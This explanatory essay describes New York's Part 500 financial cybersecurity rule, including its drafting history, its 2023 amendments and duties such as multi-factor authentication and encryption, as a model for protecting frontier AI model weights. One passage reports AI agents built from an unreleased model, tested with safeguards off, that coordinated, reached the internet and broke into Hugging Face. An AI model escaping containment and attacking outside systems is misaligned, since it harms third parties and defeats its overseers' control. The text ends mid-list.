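# New York's Financial Cybersecurity Regulation as a Model for Securing Frontier AI Developers

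## What is New York's cybersecurity regulation, and why does it matter for AI?

New York's cybersecurity regulation requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to protect their computer systems and the confidential data on them. Its formal title is "Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies", but lawyers cite it as 23 NYCRR Part 500, or Part 500. It has been in force since March 1, 2017. Firms must assess their own risks, run a security program that addresses them, adopt safeguards listed in the rule, notify the state of serious incidents within 72 hours, and file a signed statement each year on whether they complied.

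The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) wrote the rule and enforces it. The legislature created DFS in 2011, after the 2008 financial crisis, by merging the state's banking and insurance departments. In its testimony on the fiscal 2025 budget, DFS said it regulates more than 3,000 institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets. These include over 1,900 insurance companies and over 1,300 banks, credit unions, money services businesses and other financial firms.

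Part 500 is a regulation, not a statute. The superintendent of financial services, who heads DFS, issued it under powers the legislature had already granted, and DFS can revise it the same way, as it did extensively in 2023. Firms had two years to phase in the original requirements, as then-superintendent Vullo (2018) reminded their chief executives in a memo, *DFS Cybersecurity Regulation*.

The rule applies to every *covered entity*, meaning any person or firm that has, or is required to have, a license, charter, registration or similar authorization under New York's Banking Law, Insurance Law or Financial Services Law. A self-employed insurance broker can be a covered entity, although the smallest firms are exempt from many of the duties. A technology company with far more sensitive data is not covered unless its business requires one of those authorizations.

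What a covered entity must protect is its information systems and the *nonpublic information* on them. The current definition, in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500*, takes in electronic data that is not publicly available and that falls under one of three heads:

- business information whose exposure, misuse or alteration would do material harm to the firm's business, operations or security;
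- data that identifies a person in combination with a sensitive item, such as a social security number, an account number, a password to a financial account or a biometric record;
- information about a person's health or health care that comes from that person or from a health care provider.

Because that list includes business information, Part 500 covers more than customers' privacy. A bank's fraud-detection software would probably qualify, and so would the inner workings of a valuable AI model if a covered entity owned it. However, the test for business information is harm to the firm, not harm to the public.

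### The 2016 proposal and its critics

The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) published a first draft in September 2016 that was considerably stricter than the rule that followed. The draft, titled *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies*, required every covered entity to encrypt all its nonpublic information, both in storage and in transit. A firm that found this infeasible could use a substitute safeguard for up to one year for data in transit and up to five years for data in storage. The draft also required a penetration test (a staged attack on the firm's own systems) every year and a search for vulnerabilities every quarter.

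Federal regulators were asking for less than New York. *New York State Department of Financial Services Proposes Far-Reaching Cybersecurity Rules* (2016), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, contrasted New York's encryption requirement with federal guidance of the same month, which suggested encrypting data in proportion to its sensitivity. Federal banking regulators required notice of breaches involving sensitive customer data, but set no 72-hour deadline.

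The financial industry objected to the proposed regulation. A coalition of trade groups complained of "inflexible, one-size fits all requirements", CU Times (2016) reported, and banking and insurance groups called the planned start date of January 1, 2017 unworkable. Inside Privacy's *Industry Reacts to New York's Proposed Cybersecurity Regulation for Financial Services Institutions* describes testimony from the chief risk officer of Pioneer Bank, who thought a tailored, risk-based approach might manage the danger better, and from witnesses who worried about costs for small and medium-sized businesses.

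DFS received more than 150 comments and made concessions in December 2016. It moved the start date to March 1 and rewrote the sections on the security program, testing, access, log-ins and encryption so that each firm's duties would depend on its own risk assessment. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR* presents these edits as making the original intent explicit, but the texts suggest a larger change. The sections on log-ins, encryption and access privileges did not mention a risk assessment in the draft but do in the final rule, which Arnold & Porter's *Redline Comparison of Revised Proposed 23 NYCRR 500* (2017) compares with the December revision. Encryption became one of the "controls" that a firm adopts based on its assessment, and DFS removed the expiry dates on substitutes for it.

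DFS kept the annual certification, which some commenters wanted to abolish. It also kept the 72-hour deadline, but the deadline now ran from when a firm determines that a reportable event has occurred, rather than from when the firm becomes aware of one, as in the draft. DFS rejected requests to replace the regulation with guidance, to wait for a federal rule, or to let firms substitute their own controls for the rule's requirements.

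DFS also limited the new flexibility, writing that the risk assessment "is not intended to permit a cost-benefit analysis of acceptable losses". A bank could not skip a safeguard because it expected a breach to cost less. DFS did not explain why, but one plausible reason is that much of the cost of a breach falls on the people whose data is stolen, so a firm that counts only its own losses will buy too little protection.

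Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *NYDFS’ Revision of Proposed Cybersecurity Regulation for Financial Services Companies* (2017) judged that, even after the concessions, New York's proposal went beyond anything other regulators had suggested, let alone required. It also expected the effects to reach well outside the state because so many of the firms operated elsewhere too.

### Three ways to write the same duty

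Anyone drafting a security law has to choose how much to specify in the text and how much to leave to the firm, and that choice was behind the 2016 quarrel. New York, for example, has written the duty to control who can log in to a system, or something close to it, in three different ways.

A *fixed mandate* is a legal duty to adopt a stated control, leaving the firm no choice. The log-in section of the 2016 draft came close to one. It required multi-factor authentication, which means proof of identity from at least two of three sources: something the user knows (a password), has (a security token) or is (a fingerprint). The requirement covered anyone reaching a firm's internal systems from an outside network and anyone with privileged access to database servers that led to nonpublic information. Under that section, the firm's security chief could not approve an alternative.

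An examiner can check such a duty quickly, and a firm can't argue its way around it. But its wording goes out of date. Both the draft and the 2017 rule gave a text message to a mobile phone as an example of "something the user has". Criminals learned to hijack phone numbers, and in 2023 DFS removed the example.

A *disclosure law* makes a firm publish or report its practices without setting what they must be. Applied to log-ins, it would require a firm to describe how it decides who gets in, and a firm that relied on passwords alone would comply by saying so. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state's recent law on advanced AI, has a similar provision. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or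 transfer. The provision doesn't specify any controls, for log-ins or anything else. It goes further than disclosure because developers must also follow the framework they publish, but they decide what the framework requires.

Such a law requires little technical judgment from the legislature, and a developer can improve its defenses without waiting for an amendment. Whether the developer does so depends on its own motives and on how much pressure readers of the disclosure can put on it.

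A *hybrid rule* requires a security program and names some controls outright, leaves other choices to the firm's documented risk assessment, and makes executives certify the result. Part 500 is a hybrid rule. It currently requires multi-factor authentication for anyone who accesses any of a covered entity's information systems, with a narrower requirement for small firms. The chief information security officer (CISO), who is responsible for the firm's security program, may approve a substitute in writing if it is "reasonably equivalent or more secure". The firm must then review the substitute at least once a year.

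Suppose a firm depends on an old machine that doesn't support multi-factor authentication. Under a fixed mandate, the firm violates the rule until it replaces the machine. Under a disclosure law, it can keep using the machine as long as it describes its practices accurately in public. Under the hybrid rule, the CISO might put the machine behind a gateway that checks a second factor, sign a document explaining why this is equally effective, and answer for the decision if DFS asks to see the document.

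A hybrid can also be closer to one end than the other. The log-in section that took effect in 2017 told firms to use "effective controls", which "may include" multi-factor authentication. It required multi-factor authentication only for people connecting from outside, again with an exception for equivalents the CISO approved. The present version requires it nearly everywhere. DFS tightened the duty considerably but kept the written exception, so we can't tell much about how demanding a rule is just from knowing that it is a hybrid.

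### Model weights and the companies that hold them

For an AI company, the most important thing behind the log-in screen is usually the model itself. Current AI models consist largely of *model weights*, numbers that training adjusts until the model gives useful answers. The New York State Senate's text defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". The weights are stored as very large computer files. Producing them can take months on thousands of specialized chips, but anyone with access can copy them in the time it takes to move the data.

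A thief who gets the files, and who has suitable hardware and software, can run the model without having paid to train it, which is a commercial loss to the developer. The wider danger is misuse, because the developer can watch for abuse, block dangerous requests and close accounts only when people use the model through its own service. A stolen model will still refuse certain requests if it was trained to, but a modest amount of further training can remove those refusals. The developer also cannot disable a stolen copy the way a bank can cancel a stolen card number.

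Unreleased models deserve particular care. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that developers often run more advanced systems internally than they offer to the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents found a way to communicate with one another, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had stolen the weights, but the incident gives some idea of what a thief might be able to do with a similar model and no safeguards.

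The companies that train such models are *frontier AI developers*. New York law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a quadrillion operations a second, would need about four months to do that much arithmetic. A developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a *large* frontier developer and has additional duties. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register with the state. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a bank does not become a frontier developer just by using one of their models.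 Neither do companies that only host models or build products on top of them.

So the two regimes cover mostly different companies, but they now share a regulator. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, assigns its administration to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), an office within DFS that reports to the superintendent. It is unclear how far DIGIT will draw on the department's cybersecurity experience. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, speaking as acting superintendent, called it "a stand-alone office supported by DFS". DWT thinks DFS may seek the kind of leading role in AI that it has had in cybersecurity for almost a decade.

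DIGIT is just starting work. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office's first full-time employee, a deputy director, came from an AI security company. The office opened registration for large developers in November 2026. The law it will administer relies mainly on disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most powerful software in existence, must describe how they protect their unreleased weights and then do what they described. The same department requires even a state-chartered credit union to use multi-factor authentication on its systems or have its security chief justify a substitute in writing.

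## What must every company do, and what may it decide for itself?

Besides the section on log-ins, fifteen sections of Part 500 impose duties, from writing a security policy to reporting incidents. They vary considerably in how much they let the firm decide, and are easiest to follow as three layers. *Program elements* are things a firm must have but whose content it largely decides, such as an incident response plan. *Named controls* are specific safeguards the rule requires, such as a yearly penetration test. *Risk-based discretion* is the firm's freedom to choose safeguards according to its own documented risk assessment. DFS doesn't label its sections this way, and many of them mix the layers.

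A covered entity is exempt from parts of the regulation if it has fewer than 20 employees and contractors, less than $7.5 million in revenue in each of the last three years, or less than $15 million in assets. (All three tests count affiliates, at least in part.) Such a firm needs no CISO, penetration tests, encryption policy or incident response plan. It must still assess its risks, write security policies, limit access to its systems and oversee its vendors. NYDFS's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation*, a set of training slides, puts most covered entities in a middle category that must comply with most of the rule. The largest, called Class A companies, have some extra duties.

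### Program elements

The central requirement is a cybersecurity program. The current text from the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) requires the program to perform six core functions: identify and assess risks to nonpublic information, defend the firm's systems, detect attacks, respond to them, recover from them, and meet the firm's reporting obligations. Firms must be able to detect failed attacks as well as successful ones. Some commenters thought this too broad in 2016, but DFS declined to narrow it.

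Two firms could perform all six functions using almost entirely different technology. A small bank might pay an outside company to watch its network, while a global insurer runs its own monitoring center around the clock. Part 500 allows both, provided the people doing the work are qualified and there are enough of them to manage the firm's risks.

The program also needs written policies covering fifteen areas. Nine are mostly technical:

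- information security in general
- data governance, classification and retention
- inventories of equipment and its retirement
- access controls
- systems operations and availability
- system and network security and monitoring
- secure development of applications
- physical security
- vulnerability management

The other six are business continuity and disaster recovery, incident response, staff training, customer privacy, vendors, and the risk assessment itself. A senior officer or the board must approve the policies at least once a year. The firm must also turn the policies into written procedures and follow them.

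This section lists the subjects a firm's policies must cover but specifies almost nothing about their content. For example, a policy on physical security could require armed guards or just a locked cupboard. A firm must address each area only "to the extent applicable" to its operations, so a broker that writes no software doesn't need a policy on writing it securely. But a firm can't use that phrase to avoid an applicable rule because it finds the rule inconvenient.

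Each firm must designate a chief information security officer (CISO) to take charge of its cybersecurity. The New York State Department of Financial Services explained in December 2016 that this person doesn't need that title and can have other duties besides security. The CISO can work for an affiliate or an outside provider, but the firm then stays responsible for compliance and must assign a senior member of its own staff to supervise the provider.

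The CISO must report in writing at least once a year to the board or, if there is no board, to the senior officers in charge of security. The report covers the program's effectiveness, the material risks, and plans to fix material inadequacies. The board must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee the program, with advisers if necessary, and must confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources.

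DFS has set no figure for sufficient cybersecurity funding, so each firm sets its own budget. Levine's *Reading the Fine Print*, a lawyer's commentary on the department's 2023 answers to comments, quotes its statement that the CISO does not have a "blank check" and still goes through the firm's usual budget process. But DFS added that an underfunded program may put a firm in violation if the firm then can't meet its other obligations under Part 500, so those obligations set a rough minimum for the budget.

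Finally, a firm needs plans for responding to incidents, keeping the business running and recovering from a disaster. The incident plan must cover nine topics, but the firm decides what to write about each. The topics include who has authority to make which decisions, how to recover from backups, and how to analyze the root cause of an incident.

The duties attached to the plans are much firmer. At least once a year, the firm must test the plans with all the staff and managers who are critical to the response, and must test whether it can restore its critical data and systems from backups. It must also protect the backups from unauthorized changes or destruction. Criminals who lock a company's files and demand a ransom often try to delete the backups first, so protecting them is probably more useful than a good deal of planning.

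### Named controls

Part 500 requires firms to run penetration tests at least once a year from both inside and outside the boundaries of their systems. The outside test shows whether a stranger can break in, while the inside test shows how far a dishonest employee, a hacker with a stolen password, or anyone else who already has some access could get. A firm may have a qualified employee do the testing.

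Between those tests, the firm must run automated scans for known weaknesses and manually review any systems the scans don't cover. The firm's risk assessment determines how often, except that a material change to a system requires a prompt scan. The firm must then fix the weaknesses it finds in a "timely" way, starting with the riskiest, but the regulation sets no deadline in days. It is therefore much more specific about finding weaknesses than about fixing them, which is a flaw if attackers exploit new weaknesses faster than firms fix them.

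The rules on access are more specific. Users may have only the access their jobs require. The firm must limit the number and use of privileged accounts, which can change security settings or other people's accounts. It must review everyone's access at least once a year, remove what people no longer need, and promptly cut off those who leave. It must also use multi-factor authentication, covered earlier, and give all staff security training every year.

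The remaining major control is encryption, which scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a key. Under the codified section, reproduced in Justia's *Section 500.15*, firms must implement a written policy "requiring encryption that meets industry standards" to protect nonpublic information *at rest* (in storage) and *in transit* over external networks. DFS names no algorithm or product. According to Levine, it told commenters in 2023 that it generally tries to avoid mandating specific technologies. Referring to industry standards means DFS doesn't have to amend the rule whenever researchers break an old method of encryption, but it leaves some uncertainty about what the standard is at any moment.

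The sections on penetration testing and access both refer to the firm's risk assessment. Under the regulation's wording, a firm that judged its risks to be low still couldn't skip this year's access review, because the review must happen "at a minimum annually". The assessment can only add to these minimum requirements. DFS was more direct in the answers Levine quotes, describing its standards as minimum practices that all covered entities should implement "regardless of their risk assessment". Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023) likewise describes DFS as determined to set standards for larger companies rather than defer to them on every risk-based decision.

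### The risk assessment and the choices that depend on it

Above that minimum, most choices depend on the risk assessment. It must consider the firm's particular business, the information it holds, the systems it uses, and how available and effective the possible safeguards are. The firm must follow written procedures and document the result. Those procedures, in a passage of the 2017 rule that Arnold & Porter reproduced and DFS has not amended since, must include:

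- criteria for evaluating and categorizing the threats the firm faces;
- criteria for judging its systems and information, including whether existing controls are adequate;
- requirements describing how the firm will mitigate or accept each risk, and how the program will address it.

A bank might list its systems and what each one holds, then estimate how likely various attacks are and how much damage they would do. After allowing for the defenses already in place, it would rank the remaining risks and decide what to do about each. If the bank finds that fraudsters often impersonate customers by phone, it might spend more on its call center and less elsewhere.

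DFS lets each firm choose its own assessment method. Its *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, a page of guidance for firms, calls assessment frameworks useful and gives examples, including the Cybersecurity Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Firms still have a reason to choose a well-known framework, because when DFS sets a penalty, it must consider how consistent the firm's policies are with nationally recognized frameworks.

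A firm must update the assessment every year and whenever a change in its business or technology materially changes its cyber risk. According to the resource center, a merger or a plan to move key data to an outside provider very likely counts as such a change. But what is material for one firm may not be for another, so each firm also makes this judgment for itself.

Firms have not always used this freedom well. On September 10, 2026, DFS sent the industry a letter on how to conduct risk assessments. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Risk Assessments* (2026) reports that DFS had found inconsistent methods and assessments that failed to account for interconnected risks. *New York tells financial firms to update cyber risk assessments* (2026), a local news report, explains that DFS now wants firms to check, for example, whether several critical functions depend on the same cloud provider.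 DFS also expects a firm to be able to show how the assessment shaped its controls, its substitutes for controls and its decisions to accept a risk. The letter creates no new duties, according to DFS, but WilmerHale expects examiners to use it as their standard. DFS had to explain this more than nine years after the rule took effect, which is not a great sign.

The other important source of choice is the *compensating control*, a substitute safeguard that the CISO approves in writing. Part 500 allows substitutes for only a few controls, including multi-factor authentication and encryption at rest. It allows none for the yearly penetration test or access review, so a company must run the test even if its CISO considers it a waste of money.

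The table compares the main provisions. The ratings in the last column are judgments based on the provisions' wording, not a scale that DFS uses.

| Provision | What the rule fixes | What the firm decides | Room for choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core functions (500.2) | The program must perform six functions | Tools, staffing and depth | Wide |
| Policies (500.3) | Fifteen areas, with yearly approval | Nearly all the content, and which areas apply | Wide |
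| CISO and board (500.4) | A designated CISO, a yearly written report and board oversight | Who does the job, and the budget | Moderate |
| Penetration tests (500.5) | At least yearly, from inside and outside | The tester and the methods | Narrow |
| Vulnerability scans (500.5) | Automated scans, repeated promptly after material changes | How often to scan otherwise, and what to fix first | Moderate |
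| Access rights (500.7) | Only what the job requires, with a yearly review | What each job requires | Narrow |
| Risk assessment (500.9) | Written criteria, documentation and a yearly update | The method, the ranking and the response | Wide |
| Vendors (500.11) | Written policies and due diligence | Which safeguards to demand from each vendor | Wide |
| Encryption in transit (500.15) | Required over external networks, with no substitute | The product | Very narrow |
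| Encryption at rest (500.15) | Required unless infeasible | The substitute, if the CISO approves it | Moderate |
| Response and recovery (500.16) | Required topics, yearly tests and protected backups | Procedures and recovery targets | Moderate |

The rule is strict mainly about routine tasks that nearly every firm can do and that an examiner can verify from a dated record. It gives firms more discretion where they differ most, as in their dealings with vendors. A bank may have hundreds of vendors, from a payroll company with every employee's bank details to a consultant who sees a handful of files. DFS does not require all of them to encrypt data or use multi-factor authentication. The bank must decide what to require of each, based on what that vendor can access. But according to the resource center, the bank can't simply accept a vendor's own certification of compliance with Part 500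 as proof of good security.

### An old database, step by step

Suppose an insurer keeps policyholders' names and Social Security numbers in a 1990s database that can't encrypt them. These records are nonpublic information, so the duty to encrypt data at rest applies.

The insurer must first determine that encryption is infeasible, and the software's age alone doesn't prove that. The insurer might be able to encrypt the disks underneath the database, scramble the numbers before the database receives them, or move the records to a newer system. If one of these would work, the insurer may not use a substitute. Suppose the original vendor has gone out of business and each method corrupts records in testing. The insurer should write this finding down. The encryption section requires only the CISO's approval to be in writing, but Part 500 also requires a documented risk assessment, and without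 a written finding the insurer would have little to show an examiner.

The exception applies only "to the extent" that encryption is infeasible. If analysts download extracts from the database every night, the insurer can presumably encrypt those files, so it must do so. The same applies to backup copies on modern equipment.

Next, the insurer needs a substitute for encryption at rest. It might move the database to an isolated part of the network, allow only one application and two administrators to reach it, and set an alarm for unusually large downloads. Those measures would help against hackers, but unlike encryption, they wouldn't protect the data if someone stole a disk. A careful CISO would therefore add a locked room and a procedure for destroying old disks.

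To use a substitute for encryption, a firm must show that encryption is infeasible, but the substitute only has to be "effective". A firm can replace multi-factor authentication without showing that it is infeasible, but the substitute must be equivalent.

The CISO then reviews the substitute and approves it in writing. At least once a year, the CISO must review whether the substitute still works and whether encryption is still infeasible. For this review, the CISO can use the inventory and yearly penetration test that other sections require. The inventory must track when support for each system ends, where that applies, and the test can show whether the isolation holds. If a new tool can encrypt the old records without corrupting them, the insurer loses the exception, even if the substitute has worked well.

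Now suppose the same database sends records each night to a claims office across town, over a line leased from a telephone company. The insurer must encrypt this traffic, even if it considers the line private, because DFS counts leased lines as "external networks" along with public ones. DFS explained this in its 2017 answers to a second round of comments, which appear in the New York State Bar Association's *Summary of New 23 NYCRR 500*. The insurer's CISO can't approve a substitute, since substitutes for encryption in transit "can no longer be used", according to the NYDFS training slides. DFS removed that option in 2023 and gave firms until November 1, 2024 to comply.

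The insurer doesn't have to replace the database to comply. It can install a device at each end of the line that encrypts everything passing through, even if the software is old. This may be why DFS felt able to remove the exception for data in transit but keep it for data at rest. A firm can usually add encryption to a connection from the outside, while encrypting stored data may mean rebuilding an old system. If the insurer can't encrypt the connection, it has to stop sending the records that way. This duty doesn't cover traffic that stays within the insurer's own network, where the risk assessment governs again.

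### Limits on the firm's discretion

A company that assesses its own risks is tempted to understate them. Part 500 limits this partly through its definition of a risk assessment, which DFS added in 2023. The firm must identify, estimate and prioritize risks to its own operations and assets, and also to individuals, customers, consumers, "other organizations and critical infrastructure". For example, a bank that processes payments for a hospital must consider what would happen to the hospital if the payments stopped.

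This definition is broader than the test for nonpublic business information, which covers only harm to the firm. The difference would matter a great deal for an AI developer if stolen model weights could hurt other people more than the developer. However, the definition only requires the firm to include harms to others in its assessment. It doesn't set how heavily the firm must count them, or how much risk to other people is too much. A firm could list a threat to critical infrastructure, rank it near the bottom and still comply with the definition.

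A firm also cannot limit its assessment to part of its business. In 2023 some commenters wanted Part 500 to apply only to the part of a company's business that DFS regulates. Levine reports that DFS refused because an intruder who enters through an unrelated system may still be able to reach nonpublic information. Risks from a parent company or other affiliate also belong in the assessment if they threaten the firm's systems or data.

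The limits on a firm's discretion are least clear when it comes to cost. The rule clearly allows a firm to accept some risks, since its procedures must describe how it will do so. Yet DFS had written in December 2016 that the risk assessment was not meant for weighing the cost of protection against "acceptable losses". Commenters again asked for changes to the risk assessment section in the second round, but DFS left it unchanged, calling its scope appropriate and clear. In its 2017 answers, DFS did not address whether a firm may accept a risk because fixing it would be expensive. It came closest when it noted that firms had flexibility to evaluate how they could feasibly implement encryption.

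The most sensible way to reconcile these statements is that a firm may accept a risk because little harm is likely to follow, but not because the harm would cost less than preventing it. A bank could, for example, tolerate weak monitoring on a computer that holds only its published brochures. However, the remark about acceptable losses is in DFS's explanation of the rule, not in the rule itself, and Part 500 never defines "infeasible". It is unclear whether encrypting the insurer's database would be infeasible or just expensive if it required a $40 million replacement, so a firm that relies on cost alone is taking a chance.

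DFS considers cost when it writes the minimum standards. Its resource center lists the availability of more controls "at reasonable cost" as one reason for the 2023 amendments, and DFS told commenters that Part 500 "does not mandate unreasonable technical controls". In effect, DFS weighs cost against benefit once for the whole industry, rather than leaving each firm to do it.

All of these limits depend on somebody checking compliance. A firm must make all documentation and information relevant to its program available to the superintendent on request, including any parts of an affiliate's program that it has adopted. That covers the risk assessment, the CISO's approvals and the evidence behind them. The public doesn't get the same access, because Part 500 preserves the exemptions from disclosure in state and federal law. The advantage over publication is that a firm can describe its weaknesses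 to an examiner in detail without revealing them to criminals.

Part 500 does not require DFS to approve a risk assessment or a compensating control before a firm relies on it. If an insurer's CISO approves a poor substitute for encryption, it can stay in place until the next yearly review, or longer if the CISO approves it again. DFS may not find out until it examines the insurer or the insurer reports a breach.

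## What did the 2023 amendments change?

DFS's Second Amendment to Part 500, which took effect on November 1, 2023, required several safeguards that firms had been free to adopt or reject under the 2017 rule after assessing their risks. It also created a category of large companies with extra duties and spelled out what counts as a violation.

DFS and the industry bargained over the text for 15 months. The Council of Insurance Agents & Brokers (CIAB), a trade group, dates the first informal draft to July 29, 2022. A formal proposal followed on November 9 and drew more than 600 comments. DFS published a redraft on June 28, 2023, which drew more than 300. The public had 60 days to comment on the proposal and 45 on the redraft, according to *NYDFS Proposes Updated Second Amendment to Its Cybersecurity Regulation* (Sotto and La Marca, 2023).

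In 2016 DFS had proposed a strict rule and then softened it. The 2023 amendments only partly followed that pattern. The table compares seven provisions across the 2017 rule, DFS's *Proposed Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2022), its *Revised Proposed Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500*, and the adopted text.

| Subject | 2017 rule | November 2022 draft | June 2023 redraft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
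| Multi-factor authentication | Access from external networks | Remote access and privileged accounts | Anyone accessing any system | Anyone accessing any system |
| Audits of the largest firms | None | Yearly, by external auditors | Yearly, by internal or external auditors | Based on the risk assessment, by internal or external auditors |
| Outside experts' risk assessment of the largest firms | None | Every three years | None | None |
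| Approval of security policies | Board or senior officer | Board | Board | Board or senior officer |
| Chief executive in the yearly incident test | No test required | Required | Required | Only if critical to the response |
| Notice to DFS of a break-in to a privileged account | Only if reportable on other grounds | Always | Always | Only if reportable on other grounds |
| A 24-hour lapse in compliance | Not listed as a violation | A violation | A violation if material | A violation if material |

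DFS loosened six of these seven provisions after its first formal draft. The exception was multi-factor authentication, which became much stricter.

### Multi-factor authentication

The November draft kept the 2017 provision that a firm's controls "may include" multi-factor authentication, but required it for remote access to the firm's own systems, remote access to outside applications that lead to nonpublic information, and any use of a privileged account. This was a moderate extension, since a bank teller logging in at the counter could still have used just a password if the bank's risk assessment supported it.

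In a joint letter of January 2023, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA) and the Bank Policy Institute asked DFS to narrow even this proposal, requiring multi-factor authentication only for privileged accounts identified in a firm's risk assessment. DFS instead removed "may include" and the risk assessment from the section in its redraft, and required multi-factor authentication for any individual accessing any of the firm's information systems. It kept the three-part list as a lighter requirement for small firms, which the 2017 rule had exempted from the section.

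SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute objected again in August 2023. They argued that physical security already protects people working in an office, and that a keycard used to enter the building should count as the second factor. If DFS disagreed, they wanted it to restore the November wording. They also asked DFS to exempt customers who look at their own information, or at least to accept other checks for them, such as one for "impossible travel", meaning log-ins from two places too far apart for one person to have made both.

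The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also asked about keycards in its *Revised Proposed Second Amendment to Regulation 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), a letter that reproduces many of DFS's replies to the first round of comments. The Chamber called the requirement overly prescriptive because firms inevitably accept some risk.

DFS adopted the requirement in nearly the same words, with no exception for keycards or customers. The wording favors a broad reading because this section covers "any individual", although Part 500 has a narrower term, "authorized user", for people who take part in the firm's business. The keycard argument is also weak because a door reader shows only that somebody brought a card into the building. Unless the firm connects the door system to its log-ins, the computer can't check whether the cardholder is the person typing the password. A firm could still try to rely on keycards as a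 compensating control, but its CISO would have to sign a statement that they are as secure as multi-factor authentication.

Small firms have less flexibility here than large ones. Only a CISO can approve a substitute, and a firm with the small-business exemption doesn't have to appoint a CISO. A six-person brokerage without one has fewer log-ins to protect, but it must meet the requirement as written.

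The amendment is much less demanding about the quality of the second factor. After DFS dropped text messages from its examples, the Chamber asked whether firms could still use them. In the reply the Chamber reproduces, DFS called text messages weaker but "still acceptable", and encouraged methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving up their credentials).

### Inventories, scans, accounts and backups

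A firm can't protect the log-in to a system it has forgotten about. The 2017 rule listed asset inventory only as a topic for the firm's written policies. The amendment requires policies designed to produce a complete and accurate inventory of the firm's information systems. Where applicable, the inventory must show each asset's owner, location, sensitivity, end-of-support date and target recovery time. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute cited this as an example of a detailed requirement that might not age well. But those five items are fairly basic, and the firm still decides how often to update the inventory.

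Under the 2017 rule, firms had to run a penetration test every year and look for known vulnerabilities twice a year, unless they had effective continuous monitoring. In 2023, DFS ended that exception. It also replaced the twice-yearly search with automated scans, which each firm must run as often as its risk assessment calls for. Automated tools can scan a network every day, so the twice-yearly minimum had probably stopped being much use.

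SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute wanted to limit penetration tests to high-risk areas. DFS had already said, in a passage the two groups quote, that each firm determines from its risk assessment which systems and parts of its network to include. A firm must therefore test every year, but it could comply with a fairly narrow test if it can defend its choice of scope.

The limits on privileged accounts are also new, since the 2017 rule had only a general duty to limit and review access. For example, an administrator should no longer read email from an account that can delete other accounts. DFS first defined these accounts to include any that could materially change a firm's business operations. It dropped that part of the definition after commenters pointed out that it would cover customer service and human resources staff.

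DFS also dropped the proposed duty to report every break-in to a privileged account. In June 2023 it had argued that these break-ins were important enough to report in their own right, while the industry predicted a flood of trivial reports. Under the final text, a firm must report such a break-in only if it meets another test, such as being reasonably likely to materially harm the firm's normal operations.

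The requirement for protected backups is also new. The November draft didn't limit it to important systems, and SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute complained about the cost of duplicating everything. The final text covers the backups a firm needs to restore its "material operations".

### The board and the chief executive

DFS had proposed a larger role for boards than it finally adopted. The November draft required a board to have sufficient cybersecurity "expertise and knowledge", or advisers who had it, and to give management direction on cybersecurity risk. Trade groups objected that this confused oversight with management. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute also warned that other directors might defer to a single expert member, leaving the whole board less involved.

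DFS answered that it had never meant to require experts on boards. It changed the standard to "sufficient understanding" and deleted the duty to give direction. But in the same round of replies, it insisted that boards should approve security policies themselves, because relying on an intermediary would be less effective, and that chief executives should join the yearly test of the incident plan. It dropped both requirements in the final text.

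One change between the drafts and the final text probably improved the rule. Both drafts required the CISO to have the authority to direct sufficient resources to security. SIFMA and the Bank Policy Institute objected that underfunding is often not the CISO's fault. The final text instead requires the board to confirm that management has allocated enough resources, so the duty now falls on people with power over the budget.

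### Class A companies

The amendment's extra duties for large firms apply to *Class A companies*. Summaries often get the definition wrong. JD Supra's *NYDFS Releases Major Update to Part 500* (2023), for instance, gives the tests for employees and total revenue but leaves out the $20 million minimum. Under the final text, a covered entity is a Class A company if it meets the first condition below and either of the other two:

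- It had at least $20 million in gross annual revenue in each of the last two fiscal years, counting all of its own business operations and its affiliates' operations in New York.
- It had more than 2,000 employees, averaged over the last two fiscal years, counting affiliates' employees wherever they are.
- It had more than $1 billion in gross annual revenue in each of the last two fiscal years, counting all of its own and its affiliates' operations wherever they are.

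Affiliates count only if they share information systems, cybersecurity resources or any part of a cybersecurity program with the covered entity. CIAB's *NYDFS Releases Updated Proposed Second Amendment to Part 500 Cyber Regulations* reports that CIAB suggested this limit and that DFS accepted it. DFS didn't accept a further suggestion to count only affiliates that are covered entities.

Suppose a New York insurer has 150 employees and $25 million in revenue, and belongs to a group with 40,000 employees worldwide. The insurer is a Class A company if the group's security team protects its network, but not if it shares no systems, security staff or security program with the group. A firm with 3,000 employees and $15 million in revenue isn't a Class A company either, unless its affiliates' New York revenue brings the total up to the minimum.

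Besides arranging independent audits, a Class A company must monitor what people do with privileged accounts and adopt several technical controls:

- **Privileged access management**, a type of software that controls and monitors the use of powerful accounts.
- **Automatic blocking of commonly used passwords.** Where this is infeasible, the CISO may approve an equivalent in writing each year.
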